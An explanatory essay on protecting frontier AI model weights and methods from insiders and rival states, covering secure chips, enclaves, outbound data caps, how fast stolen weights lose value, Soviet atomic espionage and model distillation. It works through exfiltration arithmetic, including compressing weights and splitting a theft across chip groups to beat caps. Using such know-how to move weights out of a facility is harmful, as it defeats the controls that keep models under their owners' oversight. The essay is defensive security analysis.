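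The draft also aims to keep people like C from reading the weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control can read whatever is in memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only on the chip and block the server from reading the chip's memory. C could then keep the machines running without being able to read the weights.

Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks. Existing chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining several approved operations into one that leaks the weights. Manufacturers need years to design new security features into a chip, and until they do, C still needs a second person in the room.

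### Which research has to happen inside

Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and running the model all require the weights, so they have to happen in an enclave. Researchers can write code, plan experiments and test ideas on less dangerous models outside it. Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities require only the model's answers, so B could question the model without entering the enclave.

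The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, which would affect interpretability researchers most. They typically load a model, change one thing, look at the result and decide what to try next. A researcher who does this 40 times a day would manage about eight if every change became a new program that took an hour to test and sign. The company could sign one general tool and let researchers adjust its settings, but reviewers would then have to check that no combination of settings leaks the weights. Researchers could also explore smaller models outside the enclave, but some behavior may appear only in the largest model.

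Interpretability research also produces a lot of data. If a model represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers at a given layer, recording that layer for a 1,000-token text takes 20 megabytes. Sending that record over a connection capped at 100 kilobytes per second would take more than three minutes. Researchers would have to analyze the data inside the facility and take out only their conclusions.

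The ban affects automated research less. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many experiments themselves, and would allow those experiments to run in confined parts of the outer network without a full human review. Some of the work most useful for finding hidden flaws in a model would therefore slow down more than work on making models stronger.

### Twenty-three days or a tenth of a second

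If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing line can carry 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole line. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 231 days. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method, about three pages of text, would pass through the slower line in a tenth of a second.

A cap on outgoing data protects weights well because it doesn't depend on identifying the spy. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. But a thief can shrink the file first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per parameter, or learned number, is likely feasible. If the original file uses eight bits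 per parameter, the two times fall to about 3 days and 29 days.

A tight cap would barely affect people who read the model's answers. If each of the invented facility's 1,000 staff took out 10,000 words a day, they would use the 100-kilobyte-a-second line for about ten minutes a day. But a thousand AI agents, each producing 200 bytes of text a second around the clock, would need twice the line's capacity. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, or having the strong model send out a plan that weaker models carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the strongest model answer questions in a few bits while a weaker one writes the full text.

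Limiting outgoing data works much less well for a model that the company sells. If customers received a trillion tokens a day, that would be about 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the file. The company could cap each group of chips separately, but a thief who controlled 1,000 groups could take a different piece from each and have the whole file in under six hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends also matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. It reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. The SL5 design avoids the problem by covering only models that the company uses internally, since a network with no outside connection can't serve the public.

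### How fast stolen weights lose value

A cap on outbound data only has to delay a thief until the weights are no longer worth stealing. Weights lose value partly because matching an old model takes less computing power over time. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

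Newer estimates disagree about the speed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and found a roughly sixfold fall each year. Their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold, mostly because they couldn't determine precisely how much extra computing power improves a model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) averaged four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to one that measures the cost of running models instead of training them.

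| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to halve | Cost of matching a $100 million model after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | About threefold | 8 months | About $12 million |
| Tadepalli | About 2.5-fold | 9 months | About $16 million |
| Ho and colleagues | About sixfold | 4.6 months | About $3 million |

The last column counts only better algorithms and ignores cheaper chips, so the real cost would probably fall faster.

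Weights also lose value when someone gives away an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months at hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found a similar gap of four to seven months. The gap may be wider than public tests suggest, because developers can train on public questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

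These figures give a rough idea of how tight a cap needs to be. If the thief can compress the weights to 250 gigabytes, the theft would take four months at about 24 kilobytes per second and ten months at about 10 kilobytes per second. By then the thief could download an equally good model for free. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the actual limits.

A model that can do AI research by itself is an exception, and it is the main case the SL5 draft is meant to address. A thief could use it to develop its successor, so the theft might still matter long after the model itself was outdated. A stolen hacking model becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the flaws it can find, and a thief would use it before they did.

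### How long a method stays useful

A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, even though it isn't itself a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone stealing the technique of learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful, before it was published. They think some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

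The most valuable algorithmic advances may be few. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Developers published both, so this evidence can't show how long either would have stayed secret.

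Both changes also help more in larger training runs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithms became nearly 7,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. A thief with a small cluster would therefore gain little from most stolen methods. American limits on selling advanced chips to China may protect methods better than anything a laboratory does with its own network.

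### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had sped up the Soviet program by at least 18 months, and most later estimates fall between one and two years. Nobody can verify these estimates, because they depend on how long the program would have taken without espionage.

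Spying might have saved the Soviets less time. The bomb needed plutonium, and the reactor that produced it started up only in mid-1948, after years of trouble finding enough uranium. Better knowledge of the design couldn't shorten that wait. The Soviets copied the American design for their first test, then in 1951 tested one of their own that was lighter and more powerful, so their scientists were evidently close to being able to build a bomb without the American design.

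An AI rival could hardly save 18 months by stealing secrets, because the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, are only four to ten months behind. But time matters more in AI, because at RAND's halving rate, 18 months of progress cuts the computing power needed for the same performance to just over a fifth. AI secrets also go out of date faster than the bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945, which was still good enough to copy in 1949.

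A spy at an AI company therefore has to keep reporting to stay useful, and catching one after a year does more good than it did in the nuclear case. In 1970 the Defense Science Board advised against counting on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. That estimate looks about right for AI, and may be optimistic.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without reaching anyone inside the company. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

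In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say this has been happening since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used cloud providers, resellers, shared premium subscriptions and proxy services called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from.

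A billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes of text, or 1/500 the size of the hypothetical weights file, and would cost $20,000 at $20 per million tokens. The buyer would still need a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it, and would learn only what it asked about.

The agencies say that distillation is at the core of these companies' development and significantly shortens it. They infer the first claim from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because it shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much their models depended on it. Some details also look wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions.

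If the agencies are broadly right, the four-month lag depends partly on distillation, so stolen weights would stay valuable for longer if American companies stopped distillation. Insiders would then become more attractive targets, as Anthropic expects.

Vetting staff and guarding weights don't prevent distillation, because the answers go to paying customers. The agencies recommend that companies share intelligence with each other, subtly alter the answers they give to suspects, and watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. Altering answers would give wrongly suspected customers worse results without their knowing why. A company can't avoid distillation entirely unless it stops selling the model.

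### Machines, people or neither

Machines can provide most of the protection for weights. If the chips worked as intended in the draft, the invented facility could worry less about its 15 administrators. It would still have to trust the people who move encrypted drives and the reviewers who sign code, since a corrupt reviewer could approve a program that leaks the weights. People in those jobs need deep vetting regardless of citizenship. A's citizenship would hardly matter to the security of the weights, because A would have no way to take them.

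Technical controls can only partly protect dangerous capability evaluations. They can restrict who may question a model with reduced safeguards, and they can record every answer. But a dangerous answer may fit on a page, so a cap on data transfers doesn't help, and the person who reads it can remember it. An answer about a software flaw loses most of its value once someone fixes the flaw, whereas instructions for a weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

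No technical control can protect an algorithmic insight once a person has learned it. Such controls could still help more than the bandwidth arithmetic suggests, because the people accused at AI companies didn't rely on memory. Linwei Ding uploaded files, and Xuechen Li and Abdulrahman Alfozan are accused of doing the same. A network with no outside connection would have blocked such uploads, but not the recorder that Alfozan allegedly hid. These cases probably exaggerate the benefit, because leaks through conversation usually leave no evidence, unlike those through files and devices.

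To get that protection, the facility would have to move all 400 researchers into closed rooms without phones. It could instead build only the enclaves, which protect the weights while most researchers keep their ordinary computers. Its methods would then be protected mainly by compartments and by the judgment of the people who know them.

Because methods go out of date, the facility could also pay A to take six months' leave before joining a competitor. California voids most agreements that bar people from working for a rival, so the leave would have to be voluntary. The SL5 draft applies its restrictions on departing staff only to weight custodians, although they leave with much less knowledge than A does.

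Garden leave doesn't stop researchers from sharing secrets while they still work at the facility. The facility has to rely on vetting to prevent that, and Thiergart and colleagues list how to screen non-US citizens as an unanswered question.
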